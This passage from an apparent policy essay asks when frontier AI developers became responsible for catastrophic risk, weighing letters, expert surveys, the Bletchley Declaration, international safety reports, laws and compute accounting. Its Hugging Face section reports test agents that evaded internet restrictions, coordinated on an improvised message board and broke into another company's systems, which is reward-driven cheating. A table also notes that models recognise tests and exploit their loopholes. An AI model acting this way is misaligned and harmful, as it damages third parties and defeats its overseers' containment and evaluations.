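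The 2022 answers were just as mixed. A quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while nearly half put it at 10% or more. AI Impacts also asked some of them how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and the median answer was 10%. The second outcome is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap still suggests that many gave rough impressions.

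The surveys therefore can't show how dangerous AI was. About four in five of the people invited didn't respond, and those who did may have been unusually worried about AI or unusually annoyed by such worries. But the surveys do record expert opinion, which matters for deciding whether a developer could rely on dissent. After AI Impacts published the 2016 results in mid-2017, a developer could no longer claim that most machine learning researchers thought the danger negligible, though it could still claim that most of them thought other work mattered more.

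### The four questions again

| Work | Which harm? | Mechanism or evidence? | Reach and dissent | Precaution proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January letter, 2015 | Loss of control, but only in the attachment | A mechanism, no evidence from working systems | Very wide; Ng and others thought the danger remote | Research |
| July letter, 2015 | An arms race in autonomous weapons | Technology that was nearly ready | Very wide | A ban |
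| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Accidents short of catastrophe | A clear mechanism, soon with an example from a game | Builders | Five lines of research |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Catastrophic and existential risks | None | Heads of laboratories | Planning in proportion to the risk |
| *Malicious Use*, 2018, and GPT-2, 2019 | Deliberate misuse | Working systems | Wide; many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating | Considering misuse before publication |

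For loss of control, none of these works does well on every question. The Asilomar principles mention the harm but give no evidence for it. *Concrete Problems* describes a mechanism that engineers could test, but deliberately does not connect it to catastrophe. Any case for notice before 2020 therefore depends on reading the works together. It is fair to expect that of the large laboratories, since their staff wrote or signed most of these works. A small start-up or a foreign ministry would have a better excuse for missing the connection.

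### Does a call for research admit a danger?

The signatories of the January 2015 letter can object that they asked for research and did not admit anything. Evidence of what they believed at the time supports them. In the week the letter was released, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* described it as "not ominous at all" and blamed the press for the alarm. Littman (2015) complained of headlines like "Top Scientists Have an Ominous Warning About Artificial Intelligence". Two signatories played down the danger within weeks. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015), Bengio worried that "crazy people" who believed claims of extreme danger might attack researchers, and Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, wanted to teach the public the difference between Hollywood and reality.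 Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) reported that Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence, though both its founders had signed the letter.

This is a good defence against a charge of recklessness but a weaker one against the claim that the signatories had notice of the risk. Someone who insures a house doesn't expect a fire, but can't later claim that the possibility never crossed his mind. Similarly, a person who signs a call for research into whether machines might escape human control accepts that the question is open. He may expect a reassuring answer, but he needs to find out whether he is right if he goes on building.

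Treating every call for research as a confession would also discourage firms from investigating the danger. The January letter should therefore count as notice to everyone who could be expected to read it, so that signing it does not increase anyone's responsibility.

### Signatories alone, or the whole field?

The January letter seems to have put some non-signatories on notice too. Ng declined to sign it, but he knew the argument well enough to answer it in public within seven weeks. One could count only the signatories, since a signature is easy to prove and nobody can be sure what a non-signatory read. But it would be strange to excuse Baidu because Ng declined to sign and hold Facebook responsible because LeCun agreed to.

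The choice makes little difference for the largest developers. If a firm has the knowledge of anyone with authority to direct its work, then Hassabis's signature put Google's AI division on notice, LeCun's did the same for Facebook, and Horvitz's probably did for Microsoft. OpenAI had two signatories, Musk and Sutskever, from the day it opened. Baidu is the clearest example of a firm that would not have been on notice if only signatories counted.

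The letter is better read as giving the whole field a duty to investigate, but not yet notice of a known risk. The sceptical AAAI panel of 2009 had been a developer's best reassurance, but both its chairs, Horvitz and Bart Selman, signed the letter in 2015, as did AAAI's president, Tom Dietterich. AAAI's magazine later published the final version of the priorities document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), in which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark added that it was "the duty of AI researchers" to ensure that AI's impact would be beneficial. That sentence isn't in the version of 23 January, so the early signatories had not endorsed it.

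The sceptics of 2015 mostly accepted that somebody should look into the problem. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, reviewed the views of prominent researchers. He found that believers and sceptics both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, and neither wanted to panic or ban AI research. He had set out to find researchers who took the risk seriously, so his review can't show how common their view was. But this reading of the letter requires only the agreement he described, that the problem should be investigated.

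The start date then depends on what an investigation would have found. A developer who looked in early 2015 would have found Bostrom's argument, the attachment and very few experiments. By the middle of 2017, they would have found a list of testable failures by people at leading laboratories, a working example of one of those failures, and a survey in which the typical researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. So the January letter supports a start date of about 2017 for the large laboratories.

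A boat going in circles and a poll of rough guesses give enough reason to suspect a serious risk, which is the standard for sharing costs. They also justify a safety programme that costs little compared with the possible loss. They would not justify a ban on further work, and a sceptic can fairly call them thin grounds for fearing a catastrophe. OpenAI and DeepMind had begun safety work by then, and in June 2017 their researchers jointly published a method for training programs from human judgements, partly to deal with badly chosen goals. This work lessens any blame the companies deserve, but what they built would still count in an index based on past contribution.

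## Testing the 2023 statement and later dates

The case for a 2017 start date covers only the large laboratories, whose staff could be expected to connect several documents written mostly for researchers. In 2023, two short public texts reached almost everyone else: an open letter in March that asked laboratories to pause, and a one-sentence statement in May about extinction.

### A letter and a sentence

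The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) appeared about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They feared machine-made propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and "loss of control of our civilization".

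Kahn (2023), an editor at Fortune, reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter calling for a pause by 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The count later passed 31,000. The heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei) did not sign, and none of their companies announced a pause.

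All three men did sign the second text, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May. It states that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, executives from Microsoft and Google, and AI professors from Chinese universities among the other signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The release's headline called the risk "on scale with nuclear war", which went further than the statement, since a risk can deserve the same priority as nuclear war without being equally large.

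The organisers deliberately kept the sentence short. In the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and said they hoped a succinct statement would open up discussion. People could sign it even if they disagreed with one another about how AI might kill everyone or what to do about it.

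### A harm without a mechanism

The statement does very well on the first of the four questions because it clearly identifies the harm. It also does well on reach, since the heads of the three best-known laboratories signed it and newspapers around the world reported it. After that, no developer or government could plausibly claim never to have heard of the danger.

The 2023 statement fails completely on the second question. A reader who knew nothing about AI would have learned from it that important people were worried, but not why. It also gives no precaution beyond "mitigating" the risk.

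The pause letter is stronger on the second question because its notes cite research, including a 2022 paper in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the argument for catastrophe into six steps. The first is that people will be able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically by 2070, which he thought 65% likely. Two of the later steps are that making such systems safe will be much harder than making them merely attractive to use (40%), and that some will gain enough power to disempower humanity (40%). He estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the six to get about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. The numbers are guesses, but a critic can point to the step they reject, which isn't possible with a single sentence about extinction.

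One could reply that the signatures were themselves evidence. Hinton and Bengio had until recently doubted that human-level AI was close, and when experts of their standing change their minds after seeing new systems, others have some reason to do the same. A developer that had relied on their doubts could also no longer cite two of its best authorities. But expert testimony is only as good as the reasons behind it, so a careful developer would still have had to look up their reasons.

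The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the suspicion that the statement was a marketing ploy, since saying a product might end the world makes it sound impressive. That is a fair reason not to treat an executive's signature as a neutral estimate of the risk, but it doesn't explain why professors with nothing to sell signed.

The two texts also differ in what they could require of a developer. Suppose that a six-month pause cost $100 billion, and that human extinction is valued at a loss of $80 quadrillion, as before. Under Learned Hand's formula, the pause would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in 800,000. A developer who believed that the total chance was 5% would have to pause even if doing so removed only one part in 40,000 of that risk. This calculation assumes that a pause would reduce the risk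 at all, which a laboratory could reasonably doubt. That doubt would not be a reason to refuse a request for more safety research, which is roughly what the May statement supports.

Grounds for suspecting a serious risk had accumulated in experiments, papers and surveys since about 2016, so the 2023 statement did not create them. It removed the excuse of not having heard that there was a risk to look into, which had mattered most to small developers, investors and foreign ministries.

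Meta's position is slightly different, because its leaders did not sign the 2023 statement. As with Baidu in 2015, declining to sign a warning is no evidence that a company's leaders hadn't read it. Meta's better defence is that its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had considered the argument and rejected it.

### Governments on record

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023).

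The governments wrote that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned problems in keeping AI under human control. They gave no evidence for any of this, but they did give a reason to worry, which was that nobody fully understood what the models could do. They assigned developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, and named testing and evaluation as precautions.

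The declaration is not a treaty, and the governments that agreed to it did not commit to an estimate by using the word "potential." But all of them, including China, would find it very hard to argue later that they lacked notice in 2024. China's inclusion matters because a start date accepted only by Western governments would be hard to apply to Chinese developers.

Companies also went on record. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten firms joined a smaller group of governments in a separate discussion of safety testing that built on the declaration. Meta, the French company Mistral and Musk's new firm xAI took part. China's government was not in this group. After this, Meta could no longer treat the testing of frontier models as somebody else's concern, though its presence doesn't show that it had come to fear extinction.

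### The closest counterpart to the IPCC

The first IPCC report, published in 1990, gave that year scientific authority as a start date for counting responsibility for climate change. The nearest equivalent for AI is the review of evidence that governments commissioned at Bletchley, with Bengio as chair. Bengio (2024) described the research as "not yet settled science" in the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The 75 experts who contributed thought AI-enabled attacks and loss of control could emerge as systems improved, but reported that researchers disagreed about how likely these were.

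Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published in January 2025, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The report separated harms that were already "well established" from risks for which evidence was "gradually emerging". More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. The table compares the two editions.

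| Harm | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fake intimate images | Well established | Well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common they are |
| Cyber attack | AI can do tasks of low and medium complexity; state-sponsored groups are exploring it | Criminals and state-linked attackers actively use it; in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software |
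| Biological attack | In some tests AI planned better than experts with internet access; one company raised its risk rating from low to medium | Several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that models would help novices; the remaining practical barriers are hard to assess |
| Loss of control | Current systems can't cause it; experts' views range from implausible to likely within several years | Current systems still can't cause it, but they more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them |

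The harms in the first row are real, but they are not what people mean by the grave risk from frontier AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the evidence for the other three is uneven. They found robust evidence for cybersecurity problems but had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks that depend on future capabilities.

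Nobody can measure progress towards loss of control as scientists could measure the build-up of greenhouse gases, so in that respect 2025 is a weaker start date for AI than 1990 is for climate change. It is stronger in another respect, because the AI reviewers could point to attackers who were already using the technology, while the build-up of greenhouse gases was only a step towards harm.

Governments also have more of a stake in the IPCC's findings, because they approve the summary of each report line by line, while the AI panel gave only technical feedback. The United States, where most leading developers are based, had a nominee in 2025 but is not on the 2026 list of nominating countries. Bengio had signed the extinction statement, which might make a sceptic doubt the report's balance. But the contributors to both editions included Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the best-known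 critics of such warnings, and the text openly reports disagreement about loss of control.

Choosing January 2025 as the start date would mean waiting until an official body had reviewed the evidence. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may adopt useless measures if they act early, but may be too late if they wait for conclusive evidence. A developer faces the same choice with less excuse for waiting, because it produces much of the evidence. The company that raised its biological risk rating had notice from its own tests before any international panel summarised them.

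### What researchers have estimated since 2023

AI Impacts ran its largest survey in autumn 2023, a few months after the extinction statement. It contacted people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences, and about 15% replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers.

The survey repeated the two questions from 2022 about extinction or a similar loss of power, and added a version limited to the next 100 years. Each respondent got one of the three. Depending on the version, 41.2% to 51.4% of respondents put the chance above 10%. For the version about future AI in general, which 1,321 people answered, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

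The median in 2022 had also been 5%, so the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 does not seem to have changed the typical estimate, although the 2023 survey drew on a wider group. This counts against the idea that experts discovered the danger in 2023. However, more people outside the field had heard of their estimates by then.

The method has attracted criticism, and the survey's leader defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she also mentions a 2024 round whose results were still to come. Choosing people by their publications at least avoids drawing the sample from people who chose to attend a debate about extinction, who are not typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at such a debate at Harvard, asked a version of the same question beforehand, gave an average estimate of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. Some of the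 researchers who chose to answer a survey about AI may not be typical either.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. In it, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro's argument about self-protection and resources. Those least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. Some of the dissent may therefore have come from people who had not examined the argument, and such dissent should do less to excuse a developer. But people who find an argument silly rarely learn its vocabulary, so the survey can't show that reading more would have changed their minds.

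Forecasts for smaller disasters are much higher. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) for the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. In a tournament the institute held in 2022, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at only 0.38%, while AI specialists put it at 3%. The questions differ too much to compare directly, but the results suggest that someone can doubt extinction and still expect serious harm.

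### The sceptics

LeCun puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero. He argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, that engineers will be able to build in suitable goals and limits, and that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He has no obvious gap in technical knowledge, since he shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks.

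If LeCun is right that the grave risk isn't real, responsibility for it has no start date, past or future. If he is right only about language models, the danger might still come one day from another kind of system, and an index based on the computation used to train language models would measure the wrong thing.

Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, argue that nobody has shown how large the risk is. They consider estimates of the chance of extinction from AI too unreliable to guide policy, because the estimates are based on neither a record of similar past events nor a tested theory. They also expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to manage it with ordinary safety methods, as with other technologies. On this view, a start date might come later, once someone had produced the missing evidence.

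Other critics thought the 2023 warnings drew attention away from harm companies were already doing. The first work cited in the pause letter is a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models, but the paper's listed authors publicly rejected the letter. They thought AI companies were responsible for present harms such as bias and the exploitation of workers.

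The strength of these objections depends on what responsibility requires. If it requires knowledge that harm would follow, the objections succeed, since nobody knows that AI will cause a catastrophe. If it requires only reason to suspect a serious risk, the sceptics need to show that the suspicion was unreasonable. That is hard when the typical researcher in the largest survey puts the risk at 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that many unreliable guesses don't add up to a reason, and they are right that such guesses can't establish the size of the risk. But a developer doesn't need a precise figure to see that it should pay for testing.

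Governments might spend heavily on protection against a danger that turns out to be imaginary. If they had good reason to spend the money at the time, it still seems natural to charge the developers whose work prompted the spending, just as a factory that stored suspicious barrels might have to pay for an inspection that found only water. A committed sceptic will answer that the governments panicked and should bear the cost themselves.

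Even on the sceptics' view, start dates for narrower harms may already have passed, because recognising the risk of scams, fake intimate images and AI-assisted hacking does not require any theory about superintelligence.

### Binding duties

Under the laws-before-liability principle, the start date depends on when the law first required something of frontier developers, and there are at least three candidate dates. One is 2 August 2025, when the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply. These rules require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A model counts as one of these by default if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance.

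California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in April 2026. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from a Geneva security institute, notes that California requires developers to report critical safety incidents and that New York will give them about 72 hours to do so. At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 calls for agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give them up to 30 days' access to new models before release.

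These dates are poor evidence of when notice began, because legislators were reacting to dangers people had discussed for years. They also don't fully meet Bou-Habib's requirement of binding targets. The European and American laws require developers to manage and report risks, but they don't cap how much computation anyone may use or divide a safe total among developers. On a strict reading of his principle, the start date for AI is still in the future.

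A less strict reading would count responsibility from the date of each developer's first legal duty. The count would start in August 2025 for a company that sold models in Europe, and would not start at all for one that operated only where no such duty applied. This would be odd, because a company could avoid responsibility for its contribution to a worldwide risk by changing where it sells its models.

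### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented case so far of AI agents doing damage outside a test.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their usual safeguards for the test and tried to cut them off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the internet restrictions, shared discoveries through an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to their test problems. Many already had the answers they needed but continued because they had wrongly concluded that the test required more.

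Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system. The company had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible and called the incident unprecedented, and in August described it as a "warning shot".

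No human had told the agents to attack another company. OpenAI traced their behaviour partly to training that had rewarded cheating, and illustrated the problem with the boat-racing program that its researchers had described in 2016. The same mechanism had now harmed an outside company, so engineers who had dismissed the boat as a curiosity had less reason to dismiss the problem.

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, which is the sense that worries people most. The incident did not meet that definition, because Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and OpenAI shut away the model that had done most of the damage. The agents were trying to get a better test result, and nothing in the official accounts suggests a plan beyond that. The incident is therefore strong evidence about cyber attacks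 and weak containment, but weaker evidence about extinction.

July 2026 would be much too late as a start date for the whole field, because it would excuse everyone until the first harm had occurred, even though people had warned of the risk for years. The date is more useful for judging OpenAI's conduct. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance, and OpenAI resumed the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

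If responsibility depended only on what senior managers actually knew, the company might be excused until July. Under an objective standard, it would be judged against what a competent developer would have done with the team's observations, which is probably to pass them to whoever could stop the tests. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes late May, which matters most for notice.

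### The candidates side by side

| Candidate date | Which harm? | Mechanism or evidence? | Reach and dissent | Precaution proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Extinction | Detailed mechanism, little evidence | Builders and interested readers; experts divided | Solve the control problem first |
| The 2015 letter and later work, to mid-2017 | Loss of control, if read together | Testable mechanism; a game; a survey | Large laboratories; many thought the danger remote | Safety research |
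| Pause letter, March 2023 | Four harms, including loss of control | Cited research | Very wide; the largest laboratories did not sign | A six-month pause and outside audits |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction | None | Every major developer; Meta's leaders did not sign | Unspecified |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Catastrophe through misuse or loss of control | None, beyond poor understanding of models | 28 countries and the EU, including China | Testing and evaluation |
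| First full international report, January 2025 | Each harm separately | A review of the evidence, strongest for narrower harms | Governments and developers; open disagreement on loss of control | Many methods, all with limits |
| First binding duties, from August 2025 | Serious risks from the most capable models | Not their purpose | Developers within the law's reach | Assess, reduce and report risks |
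| Second international report, February 2026 | Each harm separately | Robust for cyber, less so for the rest | As in 2025, without a listed American nominee | Several safeguards in layers |
| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | Cyber attack by AI agents | A real event | Worldwide; its meaning for extinction is disputed | Better containment and monitoring |

No single document does well in every column. The best account of the mechanism was available by 2014, the widest reach came in 2023, and the strongest evidence is from 2025 and 2026. Judging each document alone would favour one of the international reports. But a developer in June 2023 had more than the one-sentence statement to go on. It could also read the research that the pause letter cited, look up the survey results, and run tests on its own models. If notice depends on what a reasonable party could have learned, then from the date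 of the statement nobody building frontier AI had a good excuse for failing to look into the risk.

One objection to starting the count at the 2023 statement is that doing so combines the statement's reach with evidence from elsewhere, which makes the date look better supported than it was. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims that the statement proved the danger. It matters less for the claim that the statement gave notice of the danger, because a warning doesn't have to include the evidence behind it.

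### Different dates for different harms

People suspected loss of control long before the other two grave harms, but the evidence for it is still the weakest. Turing raised it in 1951, and in 2026 the experts still relied largely on theory and laboratory studies. Brundage and his colleagues warned of AI-assisted hacking only in 2018, but by early 2026 investigators had many real cases. The evidence for biological misuse falls between the two. Developers had worrying test results by 2024 and 2025, but nobody has shown how far a model would help someone who still had to obtain materials and carry out the laboratory work.

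A scheme could therefore use three start dates, one for each harm. If the standard is reason to suspect a serious risk, the large laboratories might have met it for loss of control in about 2017, for cyber attack in 2018 and for biological misuse a few years later. If the standard is the stricter one of demonstrated danger, cyber attack would come first, in about 2025, and loss of control would have no date yet. The order of the harms depends on the standard, which is one more reason to settle it before arguing about dates.

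Separate start dates for different kinds of harm follow from the idea that notice must be of a particular risk. A developer that knew its model might write convincing scam emails did not necessarily know that the model might help to make a pathogen. Philosophers who require people to have foreseen the specific kind of harm that occurred will insist on this distinction. Separate dates are also fairer to sceptics, since LeCun could accept a share of the cost of AI-assisted hacking without conceding anything about extinction.

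Separate start dates for the three dangers are difficult to apply because one training run contributes to all of them. The same computation makes a model better at both hacking and biology. With three dates, a run in 2019 might count toward one harm and not another, and negotiators would have three histories to argue about. Many precautions, such as testing a model before release or keeping the ability to withdraw it, also work against all three harms. California's law treats the three together, with a definition of catastrophic risk that covers help with biological weapons, cyber attacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control.

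The start date should depend on what the money is for. If governments set up a fund to protect hospitals from AI-assisted hacking, its start date should depend on when developers had reason to expect such attacks, and a dispute about superintelligence shouldn't delay it. The same goes for a fund to detect engineered pathogens. For shared costs such as independent testing or general safety research, the start date should be the earliest date on which developers had reason to suspect any of the grave harms. A laboratory with good reason to test for one danger already had good reason to pay for testing, even if it could not yet have named the others.

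## Calculating what each date does to early and late entrants

Once governments agree on a start date, they still have to decide what to count from it. Climate negotiators count tonnes of greenhouse gas. For frontier AI, governments could count revenue, frontier models released, years of frontier work, or training compute. This choice can affect what a developer owes more than the date does.

### What to count

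Revenue is the weakest of these measures. A laboratory that trained dangerous systems but had no sales would owe nothing. Revenue also reflects ability to pay, which a capacity-responsibility index already includes as C, so using it for R would mostly count wealth twice. It can also change much faster than a laboratory's contribution to the risk. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI computing.

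Counting frontier models by a fixed threshold of training compute can give a number that is far too low. Epoch AI warns that for a threshold well below the frontier, such as 10^23 operations, the true number of published models could easily be four times its projections. A developer could also lower its count without making anyone safer by releasing one large model instead of three smaller ones.

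Years of frontier work are easier to establish, but counting them gives 2016, when OpenAI had been open for a month, the same weight as 2026, when the company planned to spend $50 billion on computing.

Training compute has the strongest support among people who write about regulation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the main reasons: compute correlates with models' capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph adds that cloud companies already log and bill compute use by the hour. He proposes tradable permits for large training runs, but cautions that "compute is not harm".

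*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists further problems with training compute as a measure. Text and image models need very different amounts of it, and better methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given result. It is also a poor guide to how many people use a model, and developers have begun to shift computing from training to answering questions. The report and *Training Compute Thresholds* both recommend training compute only as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. A filter only has to place a model correctly above or below a threshold, whereas an index would count every operation toward responsibility, which requires more precision than defenders of training compute claim for it.

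An index would also need rules about which operations to include. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would count abandoned attempts as well as the final run, because developers could otherwise leave out much of their work. The omission could be large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

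*Practical Principles* would also count the compute used to develop a "teacher", an older model whose output a developer uses to train a new one, but would exclude openly available resources. A late entrant that trained on a closed teacher's output would therefore have to count operations that somebody else may have performed before the start date, while one that began with a free download would not. In a scheme for sharing costs, the closed teacher's operations would then appear in two developers' totals.

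### What an old training run leaves behind

Mittiga (2019) points out in *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere long after their release. It therefore makes sense to add up emissions from different decades. An arithmetic operation from 2016 has no such lasting physical effect. It matters only through what the developer made with it, and people can reasonably disagree about how much of that is still important.

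Published methods are the clearest inheritance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much less compute a language model needs to reach a given performance than older designs did. At the computing scale of 2023, 72% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older kind of network with the Transformer, which Google researchers published in June 2017. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which DeepMind published in 2022. A 2023 start date would put both publications in the excused period, and a mid-2017 date would nearly coincide with the first.

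These methods also do more for large models than for small ones. An earlier estimate put ten years of progress in methods at a 22,000-fold saving, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress* finds that for runs of 10^16 operations, tiny by current standards, it could be only 20-fold. So the effect of an old publication can grow as later developers build larger systems, whereas the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide doesn't grow when someone else builds a bigger power station.

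Google could reply that somebody else would have found the Transformer within a few years. If so, Google added to the danger only by making later systems arrive sooner. Similarly, a developer can't recall open weights (models that anyone may download and run), but an old model adds little risk once better ones are available. The effect on competition is the hardest to measure. If OpenAI's founding made Google hurry, it has affected every model Google has trained since, but nobody knows how much.

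Counting compute gives the early years almost no weight, which is reasonable if early work mostly becomes obsolete, but if its effects last, there is a better case for counting years. Epoch AI's index of model capability, which combines results from many tests, offers some support for counting years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year. If responsibility follows progress in capability, recent years count about equally, although their compute differs enormously. However, the index doesn't measure danger, so the latest 14 points may matter more than all the earlier ones together.

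### Developers or users

Climate negotiators usually assign emissions to the country that produces them, though some philosophers would assign them to the country that consumes the goods. Mittiga cites an estimate that 23% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2004 came from making goods for consumers in another country.

Mittiga would hold consumers responsible for the emissions. He argues that factories emit to satisfy demand, and that buyers who choose the cheapest goods push factories towards dirty methods. A firm that cleaned up alone would lose business. He accepts that producers also bear some responsibility, but thinks nobody can work out separate shares, so a scheme has to assign all of it to either producers or consumers.

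Düvel and García-Portela (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Fairness in Emissions Accounting* by asking who could have known about the harm and who could have avoided causing it. People in rich countries, which import more emissions than they export, tend to be better able to do both, because they have more access to climate research and more of their emissions come from luxuries they could give up. Düvel and García-Portela call their case moderate, because some poor people live in rich countries and some producers knew a great deal.

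For frontier AI, the same two tests favour holding developers responsible, because they employ the experts and decide whether to train the next model. Demand also explains little about the early years. OpenAI had worked for almost seven years before ChatGPT gave it a mass market, and donors and investors had funded most of that work. Mittiga's argument is stronger now that OpenAI has around a billion users.

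A panel of 272 AI experts also gave developers high responsibility ratings. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked them to rate how responsible different groups were for addressing 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). For nearly every risk, the median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5, while users got at most a "moderate" rating. But the panel was judging who should deal with the risks, which depends partly on skill and authority. Governments scored about as high as developers even though they didn't train the models.

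Nuclear law provides a precedent for holding one party in a long chain liable. Tran explains that it places liability on the operator of a plant, on the assumption that the operator is best able to prevent accidents. Germany and Austria contested this when governments drafted the Paris Convention, and critics thought the burden was too great for operators. Tran doubts that the approach would transfer easily to AI, where contributions are hard to trace and a small company that builds on someone else's model may be unable to bear the cost. A small company's inability to pay is a good reason to exempt it, but a weaker reason to exempt the large developer that trained the model.

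If only some countries charge producers, factories can move to the others, and AI developers could do the same. Charging consumers avoids this problem. A government could also avoid it while charging developers, by collecting the charge on sales to its own residents, much as a carbon tariff applies to imports. The developer would still owe the money, and its customers' location would determine only which government collected it.

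The scheme should also assign responsibility to whoever decides what to train, rather than to whoever owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of its first large data centre to Anthropic, and the rent for that and part of a second site could reach $15 billion a year. Any models Anthropic trains there should count towards Anthropic's total.

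### How much of the total comes before the date

Suppose that the compute used for training grows by a factor g every year. If this year's use is 1, last year's was 1/g and the year before that was 1/g². The total so far is

1 + 1/g + 1/g² + 1/g³ + …

The total up to n years ago is the same series with every term divided by g^n. Dividing one total by the other gives a simple result:

share of the total before the date = g^(−n).

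The extinction statement was published about 3.6 years before the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval from four to six. At that rate, roughly 0.3% of all training compute to the end of 2026 came before June 2023 (5^−3.6 ≈ 0.003).

The table gives the share that each start date would excuse at three rates of growth.

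| Start date | 2.5-fold growth a year | Fourfold | Fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
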